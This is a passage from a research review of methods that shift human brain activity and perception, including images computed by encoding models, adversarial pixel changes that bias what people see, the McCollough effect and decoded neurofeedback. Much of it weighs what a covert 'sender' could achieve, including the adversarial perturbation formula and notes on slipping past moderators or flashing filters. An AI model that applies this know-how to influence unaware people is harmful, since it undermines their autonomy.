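Experiments on healthy people target whole regions, because fMRI can't distinguish single neurons. They usually start with the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI scans of eight people taken while each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs.

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used these scans to build a group model. They targeted three visual areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words. For each area, they computed 40 images and picked the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses from a set of 72,000. They then scanned six new people.

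The computed images and the best photographs both excited the three target areas more than pictures chosen or made to have an average effect. Responses to the two kinds of picture did not differ significantly in the face and body areas, but the photographs produced stronger responses in the word area. The computed images produced stronger responses than the photographs in two areas that nobody had targeted. One was a face area near the front of the temporal lobe, and a second round of scans replicated that result.

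In the second round, Gu and colleagues used a separate model for each person. They report that people responded more to computed images made for them than to those made for the group or for someone else. The benefit was clearer in later face areas than in the targeted area, where the advantage over other people's images was not significant. Responses differed considerably between people, with correlations between two people's responses to the same images ranging from 0 to 0.35. A small gain from personalising the images may therefore reflect the limits of the models as much as any similarity between brains.

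Shinkle and Lescroart also tested their images by scanning two people. They targeted five areas: the early visual area V3, and later areas that respond mainly to objects, faces, bodies and scenes. They compared each area's response to the images made for it with its response to images made for the other areas. In both people, four of the five areas responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant for the face, body and scene areas in one person, but only for the face area in the other.

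To test whether the images would work on new people, the researchers computed another set from the average predictions for four people and showed it to four others. V3, the face area and the body area each responded significantly more to the images computed for them. The scene area also responded more to its own images, but the difference wasn't significant. The responses were about as large as in the first experiment. These results show that computed images can activate one visual area more than another in new people. They don't show that computed images activate an area more strongly than photographs do, because the experiment only compared computed images with each other.

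For visual areas, Chen and colleagues relied on predictions alone. Their method made images of faces for the face area, buildings and landscapes for the scene area, and letter-like patterns for the word area. When they targeted strong responses in both the face and scene areas, the images showed people in front of buildings. When they targeted a strong response in the face area and a weak one in the scene area, the background disappeared.

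The team also made separate images for each of the eight people in the dataset. The face-area images for two people emphasised young children, while those for another mostly showed groups of adults. Pairs of people whose best photographs were alike tended to get similar computed faces, with a correlation of 0.80. The models may well have captured real differences between people, but the team did not test the personalised images in a scanner.

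Zhao and colleagues (2026) also only predicted brain responses, in *Structured Visual Landscape*, a study they describe as "entirely in-silico", meaning done only on a computer. They trained a model to place pictures that excite a brain region around one point and pictures that quieten it around another. Moving a picture towards one of these points changes its predicted effect, without a long search for each new image.

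The method improves on an earlier one mainly in lowering predicted activity. In a scene area, it lowered the predicted response by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for the earlier method. In the face area, it raised the predicted response by 0.89, slightly less than the earlier method's 0.98. The predictions depend on whose brain the model represents. For a word area, the predicted reduction was 0.28 with the original person's model and 0.09 with another person's.

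### Attempts on the amygdala

Making a face area respond to faces is of limited use for changing how people feel, so several groups have turned to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps process emotion.

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted encoding models to scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They then computed images to excite the amygdala and its parts. Most of the images had the intended effect in the models, but nobody was scanned while viewing them. The models also predicted amygdala activity poorly, with an average correlation of about 0.05 between predicted and recorded activity, compared with 0.22 in early visual cortex. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for well under 1 per cent of the variation, although much of the rest may be noise in the recordings.

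When Jang and Kragel gave the models standard emotional photographs, the predicted amygdala response rose as pleasant pictures became more pleasant and as unpleasant pictures became more unpleasant. If the real amygdala behaves the same way, exciting it would not alone determine whether a person felt pleasure or distress.

Chen and colleagues tested amygdala images in people. They started with 65 photographs with predicted responses near zero and computed two new versions of each, one to raise amygdala activity and one to lower it. For comparison, they picked the 65 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 65 with the lowest from the pool of 72,000 that Gu's team had used. Seven new people saw all the pictures twice in a scanner, and the team excluded one for moving too much.

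The computed images raised amygdala activity compared with the original photographs (p = 0.000008). Images meant to lower it had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Neither set did better than the best ordinary photographs. The ordinary photographs with the lowest predicted activity did lower it significantly.

The images that raised amygdala activity mostly showed people with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. Those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles without people. The amygdala's response to expressive faces was already well known, so the computed images largely reproduced an existing finding.

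The researchers averaged the six people's responses to each picture and then compared the pictures. The small p-value is therefore good evidence that other images of the same kind would work on these six viewers, but weaker evidence about how many other people would respond.

The images also affected regions outside the amygdala. Activity in 63 of the 378 brain regions that the team examined changed significantly with both the computed and the natural high-response pictures. Many of these regions process what the pictures show, so a sender who targets the amygdala with a picture of a face also triggers the rest of the brain's response to that face.

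Researchers hoped for emotional effects from the start. In 2019 Bashivan told MIT News that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might help treat mood disorders. A related patent filing, *Software and Methods for Controlling Neural Responses in Deep Brain Regions*, includes a claim on images "configured to elicit an emotional response". The claim sets out what the inventors want to protect, but it isn't evidence that the images work.

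### Sentences that drive the language network

The same approach works with text. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, targeted language-processing areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. Their encoding model used features from the 2019 language model GPT2-XL. EL Gazette, a magazine for English teachers, reports that the team chose 500 sentences from a collection of 1.8 million, 250 meant to produce strong responses and 250 meant to produce weak ones.

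Both sets of sentences worked when the team tested them in new people. To find out why, the researchers examined 11 properties of the sentences. The strength of the response depended largely on how well-formed a sentence was and on its surprisal, a measure of how hard its words are to predict from the words before them. A summary on a Springer Nature site, also titled *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, opens with the example "I'm progressive and you fall right," which has familiar words and a normal structure but is hard to understand.

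Such a sentence doesn't persuade readers of anything. It is a less direct signal than a flash, though, because it would have little effect on the language areas of someone who couldn't read English. The result also doesn't show which thoughts the sentence produces. Two readers whose language areas respond equally strongly may understand it differently, or give up on it.

### Predicting the response of someone who has never been scanned

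Someone sending images or sentences over the internet would have no brain scans of the audience. The experiments by Gu, Chen and Shinkle suggest that this would not be a serious obstacle for broad targets, because images based on other people's scans worked on new viewers. The language experiment suggests the same.

General models of the brain may make the approach even easier. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TRIBE v2 (d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026). It accepts more than one type of input and can predict how the surface of the cortex will respond without being tied to a particular person. Anyone with such a model could score millions of candidate videos or sounds without scanning anybody. No published experiment seems to have used TRIBE v2 to design a signal and then measured its effect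 on people.

A model for designing signals also has to work for content missing from its training data. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing a category, such as animals, from one person's data. They trained another encoding model on the rest, predicted the person's responses to pictures from the missing category, and used a separate program to reconstruct the pictures from those predictions. The program recovered the right objects 87 per cent as often as when the person's training data included the category. The encoding model had still learned about the category from other people's scans and its underlying vision network.

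Predictions for small parts of the brain are still rough. In *StimFlow*, Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026) report an average correlation of 0.37 between predicted and measured responses in single voxels, slightly better than the competing models they tested. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is due to noise that no model could predict. With an hour of scans from a new person, their model reached more than half the performance it achieved with that person's full data. An hour in a scanner is a small burden for a patient, but the need for a scan rules out tailoring signals in this way to people who don't know they are targets.

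### What "control" means here

The papers often describe their results as controlling the brain. Tuckute and colleagues write that models can "non-invasively control neural activity" in higher areas. This is accurate in the narrow sense that the researchers chose a target in advance and its activity went up or down. But "control" can suggest more than that, and in the narrow sense, showing a stranger a portrait also counts as control because it excites their brain's face area.

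A more demanding test is whether computed signals do anything that ordinary ones can't. In people, the evidence so far is mostly negative:

| Study | Target | Effect in people | Comparison with ordinary material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Face, body and word areas | Measured in 6 people | No better than the best photographs in the targets, worse for words |
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Five visual areas | Measured in 2 people, then 4 others | Compared only with other computed images |
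| Chen and colleagues | Visual areas | Predicted only | Higher predictions than for the best photographs in most cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Amygdala | Measured in 6 people | No better than the best photographs |
| Jang and Kragel | Amygdala | Predicted only | No measured comparison |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visual areas | Predicted only | No measured comparison |
| Tuckute and colleagues | Language network | Measured in new people | Sentences picked from an existing collection |

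The monkey experiments went further, for at least two possible reasons. A human brain region contains a vast number of neurons with different preferences, so an image that is ideal for one may do little for the average. The human experiments also set a higher standard by comparing the computed images with the best 40 or 65 of 72,000 photographs. If the first reason is correct, better models may not help much when the target is a whole region. They could help more with finer patterns of activity, which Chen and colleagues' method can in principle target, though they have not tested this in people.

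Even so, a computer that only matches the best photographs could be useful to a sender. It can find suitable pictures for a brain region even when nobody knows what that region responds to, and much faster than a laboratory could by trial and error. Chen's team also altered pictures with little predicted effect so that they had a measurable one. But viewers could usually see what produced the effect in the resulting images, such as the face that excited the amygdala.

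None of these experiments shows a change in mood, belief or behaviour. The researchers measured brain activity while people looked at pictures or read sentences, and in Chen's experiment the only task was to press a button when a picture was repeated. Smiling faces might have cheered the viewers up slightly, but ordinary pictures of smiling faces might do the same. To show that computed images have an additional effect on mood, researchers would have to compare them with ordinary pictures of the same things and ask people how they felt. Similar comparisons for judgement have shown that slight alterations to an image can bias what people say they see.

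The experiments also don't establish whether the effects last. Chen's viewers saw each picture for two seconds, and the analysis covered only the brain's immediate response. Other researchers have tried to produce lasting changes by training people with feedback from a scanner, but that requires repeated sessions and a participant who agrees to be scanned.

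## Small image changes that shift what people see

The computed pictures that excited the amygdala contained recognisable things, such as expressive faces. Other researchers change a photograph's pixels so slightly that it looks almost the same, then test whether this affects what people say it shows. They borrowed the method from attacks on computer vision.

### Making an adversarial image

An image classifier is an artificial neural network that takes a picture and gives a probability for each of a set of labels, such as "bear" or "truck". To make an adversarial image, an attacker starts with a photograph of, say, a bear and picks a wrong label. As in Shinkle and Lescroart's search for images that excite a brain area, a computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels, here to raise the probability of "truck". Each step is

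*x*ᵢ₊₁ = clip(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇ log *P*(truck | *x*ᵢ)))

Here *x*ᵢ is the picture after *i* steps and *P*(truck | *x*ᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to "truck". The gradient ∇ log *P* lists how the logarithm of that probability changes with each pixel value, "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, and α is the step size. "Clip" keeps every value within a fixed distance of the original. Screens usually represent the red, green and blue in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. If the permitted distance is 2 and a pixel's red value starts at 120, the computer can only set it between 118 and 122.

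Such a change can make a classifier label the bear a truck. A person still sees a bear, and any visible change looks like meaningless noise, so most researchers thought only machines made this error. Some evidence suggested that people might also be susceptible. A change computed for one classifier often causes errors in others with a different design, and changes that cause errors in many classifiers at once sometimes look meaningful to people.

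The first tests on people were hard to interpret. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often anticipate how a machine would label adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell nearly to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They thought people were making educated guesses from features such as colour. People can also guess how a machine will label a strange picture without seeing it any differently.

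### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes that fool classifiers also affect what people see at a glance. They altered photographs to fool ten classifiers at once, and blurred the classifiers' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

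For comparison, the team turned the same changes upside down before adding them to the photograph. The amount of noise stayed the same, but the flipped changes rarely fooled the classifiers. People made more errors with the changes the right way up than with them upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points.

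Noise could also cause errors just by making a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed's team included pictures for which neither label was right. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane so that classifiers would label it a dog, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the intended label significantly more than half the time, which can't easily be explained by the pictures being harder to recognise.

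The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not when they took longer, and the altered pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time to look. In a later version with no time limit, about 50 people mislabelled 13.5 per cent of the altered cats and dogs and 8.9 per cent of the comparison pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that changes this large may hide parts of the animal that people need to see, which would explain some of the original effect.

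### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran's team then used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of one photograph side by side. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more cat-like version in some rounds and the more truck-like version in others, so a general preference for one version could not explain the results.

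People picked the intended version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a simpler experiment, both versions showed a real cat, one altered so that the classifiers would rate it as more cat-like and the other as less. People picked the intended version 3 to 5 points more often than chance. Changes of at most 2 levels had a very small but reliable effect. People chose as intended in 52 per cent of trials with the omelette type of question, whereas a classifier that had not been used to make the images did so in 85.3 per cent.

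When people had to name what an altered picture showed, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels, so these results don't mean that anyone saw a cat in an omelette. The odd question gave people no good reason to prefer either version, so even a faint influence could affect their choice. If 100 such viewers each chose once, about 52 would choose as intended, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

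### Much larger shifts

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced far stronger effects with "robustified" classifiers, which are trained on adversarial images to resist small changes. Changes that do fool these classifiers tend to look meaningful to people too.

The team instead measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible change is √150,528, or about 388. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. The team concentrated on changes of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people recognising objects. A change of 30 alters each value by about 30/388 of its range on average (root mean square),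 or roughly 20 levels out of 255.

In this experiment, 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab". When the pictures had changes of size 30 meant to disrupt recognition, about 90 per cent of answers did not name the original animal. When the team instead tried to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Changes of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal had almost none either.

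The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very brief glimpse. The method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55 per cent of the time. One graphics processor could alter 100 pictures in five minutes.

Small image changes give the sender far more precise control than stroboscopic hallucinations, where nobody has been able to choose the object a person sees. But a sender who wants people to see a dog can show them a picture of one, so altering another picture is useful mainly if it still passes for the original with a moderator, a filter or the viewer.

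### Visibility and effect

| Experiment | Change, out of 255 levels | Viewing time | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | At most 2 | Unlimited | 52 per cent as intended (chance 50) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, all sizes | At most 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 53 to 57 per cent as intended (chance 50) |
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Errors up by 4 to 9 points |
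| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary classifier | About 20 on average | 200 milliseconds | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robustified classifier | About 20 on average | 200 milliseconds | 60 per cent as intended (chance 11) |

Tiny changes bias people slightly, while large shifts seem to need changes that a viewer can see. This makes sense if people weigh the evidence in a picture. A faint trace of "cat" matters only when there is little other evidence, and a clear photograph of a dog contains a great deal of evidence for "dog". To outweigh that, the change has to add visible features of a cat. Even with the best classifier, Gaziv's team needed changes of size 9, or about 6 levels on average, before people chose the target more than 10 per cent of the time.

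So people may not be fooled at all. If a picture of a dog has recognisable parts of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed's team argued that their changes did not alter what the picture showed, because people who had more time to look still gave the original label. That argument is harder to make for Gaziv's pictures, because nobody viewed them for longer than 800 milliseconds.

The trade-off is also less well established than the table suggests, because no experiment measured both how noticeable the changes were and how strongly they affected choices across the whole range of sizes. In a pilot test for *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), people could not detect changes of size 5, which is about 3 to 5 levels out of 255, depending on which measure of size the paper used. If that result holds more widely, the smallest changes in Veerabadran's experiments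 were invisible, but the largest may have been visible.

Image changes of the same size can have a larger effect when they are designed with a better model of human vision. Elsayed's changes were probably about as large as Gaziv's but had much less effect. The same was true of changes made with the ordinary classifier in Gaziv's own experiment.

### Better models and personal images

Current models could still better predict what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images to which two robustified classifiers gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority answer of other viewers predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time, while each of the four classifiers tested did so only about half the time.

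Part of this result follows from the design. When two classifiers disagree and a person has to pick one of their labels, exactly one classifier matches the person's choice, so their average agreement has to be 50 per cent. A fairer test used 17 other robustified classifiers that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. An attacker who relies on such a classifier will therefore sometimes compute changes that alter its label but not what a person sees. This makes the shifts that Gaziv's team achieved a lower bound on what is possible, as the team points out.

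Tailoring images to individual people has so far helped only a little. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that could be read as either of two numbers. They tuned a separate model to each of 18 people's answers, then made new digits meant to look like, say, a 3 to one person and a 7 to another. The share of trials in which the two people split between the intended numbers was 3 percentage points higher than with digits that were not personalised. Among those split trials, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them was 12 points higher.

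This required about 500 answers from each person, which an app or a game could collect without a brain scanner. However, the team generated whole digits that were ambiguous from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a barely visible change to a clear picture can be tailored to one viewer.

### Open edits, sound and video

A sender who doesn't need to hide the changes can have a larger effect on what people prefer. For *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) had an AI system edit pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates while keeping the main subject recognisable. The system added things like warm lighting, plants or formal clothes, and refined its edits based on another AI model's preferences. When 154 people chose between pictures of different items, they picked the final versions 62 to 68 per cent of the time and the originals about 30 per cent. Versions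 made without refinement, by just telling the system to make a picture more appealing, were picked 56 to 62 per cent of the time.

Some of these choices may have been sensible, since better furniture makes a hotel room better. Much like advertising photographs, the edits work through what the picture shows, so they are less direct than pixel changes that seem meaningless.

Similar attacks on sound have not had a comparable effect on people. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people listened to recordings altered to make speech-recognition software produce a different sentence. The listeners still wrote down the original words correctly and hardly ever heard any of the hidden ones, though they often noticed the noise. They rated 82 per cent of the original recordings as clean, but only 36 per cent of those altered by the best-disguised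 attack. That attack took account of human hearing only to hide the noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether sounds computed to change what people hear could do so. There seems to be no published experiment in which slight changes to a video shifted what people saw.

### What the choices measure

In the experiments with subtle changes, people chose a label or picture from a short list. The experiments did not test whether the altered images could change people's beliefs or sway a decision with something at stake. Elsayed's team speculated that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran's team described this as an open question. Trustworthiness may be harder to target than an object category such as cats, because the classifiers in these experiments learned to recognise objects rather than impressions of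 people.

The experiments also did not test whether a shift lasted. The closest evidence comes from *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which used a robustified classifier to help people categorise images. Strengthening the features of the correct animal in photographs shown for 17 milliseconds raised accuracy from 75 to as much as 84 per cent. In another experiment, people learned to tell four species of moth apart. Those who trained partly on enhanced pictures later identified 58 per cent of unaltered ones correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who trained only on ordinary pictures. The benefit therefore continued after the enhanced pictures were gone, but the test came straight after the training, and people had wanted to learn and had been given the correct answer each time.

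Subliminal images are also meant to influence people without their noticing, but they do so by appearing too briefly or faintly to be seen consciously. Laboratory studies suggest that they can speed up or bias a response made moments later, though the effects are usually small and fade quickly. An adversarial image can stay in plain view for as long as the person looks, because the viewer either misses the change or, as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, takes it for noise. A computer can also produce a different change for every picture and every intended label.

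## Changes that last after the signal stops

Most effects of light and sound on healthy people, such as startle reactions, flicker hallucinations and enlarged slow waves during sleep, fade soon after the signal stops. Even a year of daily 40 Hz stimulation brought Alzheimer's patients as a whole no measurable benefit. But viewing coloured stripes can alter for months how people see black-and-white stripes, as can training in which people unknowingly learn to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity.

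### Stripes that stay tinted

The psychologist Celeste McCollough showed her students at Oberlin College orange vertical stripes and blue horizontal stripes in turn. Afterwards, the students saw bluish and yellowish tints on stripes that had no colour. She published the finding in 1965, and psychologists now call it the McCollough effect.

*Decline of the McCollough effect by orientation-specific post-adaptation exposure to achromatic gratings* (Bulthé and Op de Beeck, 2012) describes a typical modern procedure. For ten minutes, people looked at red stripes in one orientation and green stripes in another, five seconds at a time. If the vertical stripes had been red, grey vertical stripes then looked faintly green. An ordinary afterimage appears over whatever a person looks at next, but this tint appears only on stripes at the same angles as the coloured ones, and it disappears when the grey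 stripes are turned by 45 degrees.

An ordinary screen can also produce the effect by accident, without the viewer agreeing to it. *McCollough effect* (Howard and Webster, 2011), a review that McCollough co-wrote, reports that in the mid-1980s people who worked at computer terminals complained that their children's homework paper looked pink. The lines of green text on their monitors had acted as the coloured stripes.

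Viewers also don't have to notice the colours. The effect appears even when the stripes alternate at up to 50 Hz, too fast for people to consciously see that the colours differ, and it depends little on attention. People with severe memory problems caused by Alzheimer's disease or brain surgery can develop the effect normally. Software that enforces limits on flashing would probably catch the fast version, but stripes that change every five seconds are well below the limit of three flashes a second.

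### How testing shortens the effect

McCollough originally reported that the tint could last an hour or more. Jones and Holding (1975), in *Extremely long-term persistence of the McCollough effect*, suspected that testing the effect weakened it. They tested one group of 16 people five times over five days, measuring how much magenta or green light cancelled the tint. The effect declined steadily and reached zero at the last test. Five other groups of 16 waited for different periods before their first test, and showed little decline over the same five days. In further groups that waited up to 85 days, more than half of the effect remained.

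The coloured stripes were shown for at most 15 minutes, so the effect lasted at least 8,000 times as long as the signal.

Each test requires people to look at colourless stripes, which seems to weaken the tint. Bulthé and Op de Beeck had 16 people either look at such stripes or wait without them for two or five minutes, and the tint was weaker after the stripes. A second experiment, also with 16 people, compared stripes at the original angles with stripes at other angles, and only those at the original angles weakened the tint. Earlier studies found that the tint partly recovers after a rest, so looking at colourless stripes may suppress it temporarily without erasing it.

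The effect seems to weaken very little with time alone. Howard and Webster cite experiments in which it did not weaken during eight hours of sleep in the dark, or in an eye patched for as long as 25 hours.

### Why it is so durable and so narrow

McCollough proposed that some neurons respond to both colour and the angle of an edge, and that these neurons adapt. After a person has seen many red vertical stripes, the neurons tuned to red verticals respond less, so grey verticals look slightly green. But losses of sensitivity usually fade much sooner than the effect does. In 1990 Horace Barlow proposed that neurons which are repeatedly active together come to inhibit each other more strongly. This change in their connections could last longer.

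Allan and Siegel (1986), in *McCollough Effects as Conditioned Responses*, argued that the effect is a form of Pavlovian conditioning. On this view, vertical stripes become a cue for red, much as a bell became a cue for food for Pavlov's dogs. When the stripes appear, the visual system prepares for red, so grey looks greenish. This would explain why plain stripes weaken the tint, since dogs also stop responding to a bell that no longer comes with food. However, conditioning should work with many different cues, and researchers have failed to produce the effect by pairing colours with different faces. Another difficulty is that weakening the tint in one eye leaves it unchanged in the other.

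Dodwell and Humphrey suggested in 1990 that the visual system is correcting an apparent fault in the eye. Vertical edges in the outside world are not redder than horizontal ones. If they look redder for several minutes, the most likely cause is the eye's own optics, which do produce coloured fringes, so the brain shifts its neutral point for verticals towards red. Early experiments with prism spectacles support this idea. The prisms put coloured fringes on vertical edges, and the wearers gradually stopped seeing them. When the spectacles came off, fringes of the opposite colours appeared and took days to fade.

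Howard and Webster say the mechanism remains unknown, but the correction theory seems to explain best why the effect is both durable and narrow. A correction for a fault in the eye should last until something contradicts it, and everyday scenes contain few of the regular stripes that could. It also only has to link colour with the simple features that a faulty lens would affect. The tint is limited to the exposed eye and the exposed part of the retina, which suggests that the change occurs early in the visual pathway, before the brain has worked out what the picture shows. How long the effect lasts is therefore little reason to expect that a picture could change a belief or a mood for as long.

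Other kinds of exposure can also have lasting effects. After people had looked at distorted pictures of familiar faces for about 25 minutes, their perception of those faces was still altered a week later. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, people who wore red glasses over five days learned to adjust to them more quickly. About 66 per cent of this improvement remained a month later, though it was apparent only when they put the glasses on again. The greenish tint they saw on taking the glasses off was largely like an ordinary aftereffect and began to fade within half an hour.

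### Training a brain pattern with a disc on a screen

Unlike the McCollough effect, which requires only repeated exposure, decoded neurofeedback requires a live recording of brain activity. A computer uses the recording to reward people for producing a pattern that the experimenter has chosen. *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) used this method to improve people's ability to recognise stripes at one angle.

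Ten people first looked at stripes at three angles, 10, 70 and 130 degrees, while an fMRI scanner recorded activity in their early visual cortex. From these recordings the team built a decoder for each person. This is the reverse of an encoding model, since it takes brain activity and estimates what the person is seeing. The decoder gives each angle a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity in many voxels, and turns the three scores into probabilities:

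*P*₁ = exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

Here *s*₁ is the score for the target angle, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the scores for the other two angles, and *P*₁ is the probability that the activity belongs to the target. If all three scores are equal, *P*₁ is one third. If *s*₁ is 1 and the other scores are 0, *P*₁ rises to 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or about 58 per cent.

The training then took five days for four people and ten days for the other six. In each round, with no stripes on the screen, they had to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain". A few seconds later a green disc appeared. Its size depended on *P*₁, and a larger disc earned them more money. Nobody told them what the size meant, which angle was the target or what the training was for.

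At first the target pattern occurred no more often than by chance, but people learned to produce it within the first day. After the training they were better at recognising the target angle in a noisy picture, but not the other two angles. The improvement was significant at one of the four noise levels the team tested. People who produced the pattern more strongly over the whole training improved more, with a correlation of 0.87. Six other people who took the tests without the training did not improve significantly.

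None of the ten participants guessed what the disc had measured. They did no better than chance when asked to pick the angle they had trained on, though a group of ten is too small to detect slight awareness.

In this training, the size of the disc shows people when they have succeeded, and they learn from that without finding out what they have learned. The disc's light has no special effect on the visual cortex, and the training does not work by persuasion. The disc would do nothing for someone who did not want to enlarge it.

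### Red stripes, feared stripes and confidence

*Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas* (Amano, Shibata and colleagues, 2016) describes using the method to create something like the McCollough effect without showing any colour. Over three days, 12 people looked at grey vertical stripes while feedback from a disc rewarded brain activity resembling the response to red. Brown University (2016), where some of the team worked, said the volunteers were trained "surreptitiously". Afterwards, the trained group tended to see grey vertical stripes as red and, to a lesser extent, grey horizontal stripes as green.

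Vertical stripes still looked reddish to the trained participants three to five months later. Viewing coloured stripes on a screen normally leaves an aftereffect of the opposite colour, whereas this training produced the target colour itself. An "anti-McCollough effect" reported in 2008 also produces the colour shown on the screen, but Amano and colleagues note that it lasts less than a day.

The experiment would have been more convincing if some people had trained with green as the target, since the six people in the comparison group received no neurofeedback. Comparing vertical with diagonal stripes in the same people partly makes up for this.

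In *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity* (Koizumi, Amano and colleagues, 2016), 17 healthy people learned to fear red stripes and green stripes, because both sometimes came with an uncomfortable electric shock. For the next three days, the disc signalled rewards for the brain pattern of one of the two colours, while the only stripes on the screen were grey. When the coloured stripes returned the following day, people sweated less and their amygdala responded less to the colour whose pattern had earned rewards than to the other. The reduction was about as large as after ordinary treatment, in which people repeatedly see the feared object without a shock.

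The table compares the three experiments. Each effect is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People trained | Days of training | Effect | Last reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibata and colleagues, target angle | 10 | 5 or 10 | 1.8 | After the training |
| Amano and colleagues, red on vertical stripes | 12 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 to 5 months later |
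| Koizumi and colleagues, sweating | 17 | 3 | 0.6 | The next day |

The figure of 1.8 is probably too high, because it comes from the noise level with the clearest result. All three groups were also so small that chance could have changed the estimates considerably.

Confidence in one's own judgement may also be trainable. Cortese and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, rewarded frontal and parietal patterns of brain activity that accompanied either high or low confidence. They report that people became more confident or less confident in their answers on a visual task, although their accuracy did not change. Of these results, this comes closest to altering a belief, but it concerned confidence in a simple laboratory judgement.

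These experiments provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the teams overlapped heavily and Amano and his co-authors are inventors on patents related to the method. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* pools five studies with just over 60 people and notes that only a few groups worldwide have run such experiments. The first result has some outside support. *Decoding of single-trial auditory mismatch responses for online perceptual monitoring and neurofeedback* cites work by Scharnowski and colleagues in which feedback from early visual cortex also improved perception.

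How the training works is still uncertain. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues answered a published comment on their 2011 experiment with a reply about how the training could succeed at all. The usual suggestion is reinforcement learning, in which the brain repeats whatever activity came before a reward. Medical use is also still some way off. *Neurofeedback interventions for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders*, a 2026 review, calls the method a potential next step.

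### Could something cheaper replace the scanner?

A person has to lie still in an fMRI scanner for hours and try to enlarge the disc, so nobody could do this to an unwilling stranger. But the person does not need to know the purpose, and many people would happily play a game that rewarded them in the same way, so the main obstacle for a sender is the need for a scanner.

*A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* names EEG and functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which tracks blood oxygen with light shone through the skull, as more portable alternatives to fMRI. Both still require equipment on the head. The 2013 paper on auditory mismatch responses proposed using EEG to detect the brain's reaction to an unexpected sound and feeding that reaction back to the listener.

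Phones, watches and cameras can record pulse, gaze and behaviour without a brain scanner. Whether these measures could replace the scanner depends on the target. A computer could use pulse to reward excitement, or gaze to reward looking at a particular place, but a particular pattern in the visual cortex may have no outward sign. Koizumi and colleagues recorded sweating throughout the training, and it was almost unrelated to how closely brain activity matched the feared colour, so the computer could not have used sweat readings from a wristband to determine when to enlarge the disc. This result covers only one measure and one target, and doesn't rule out others.

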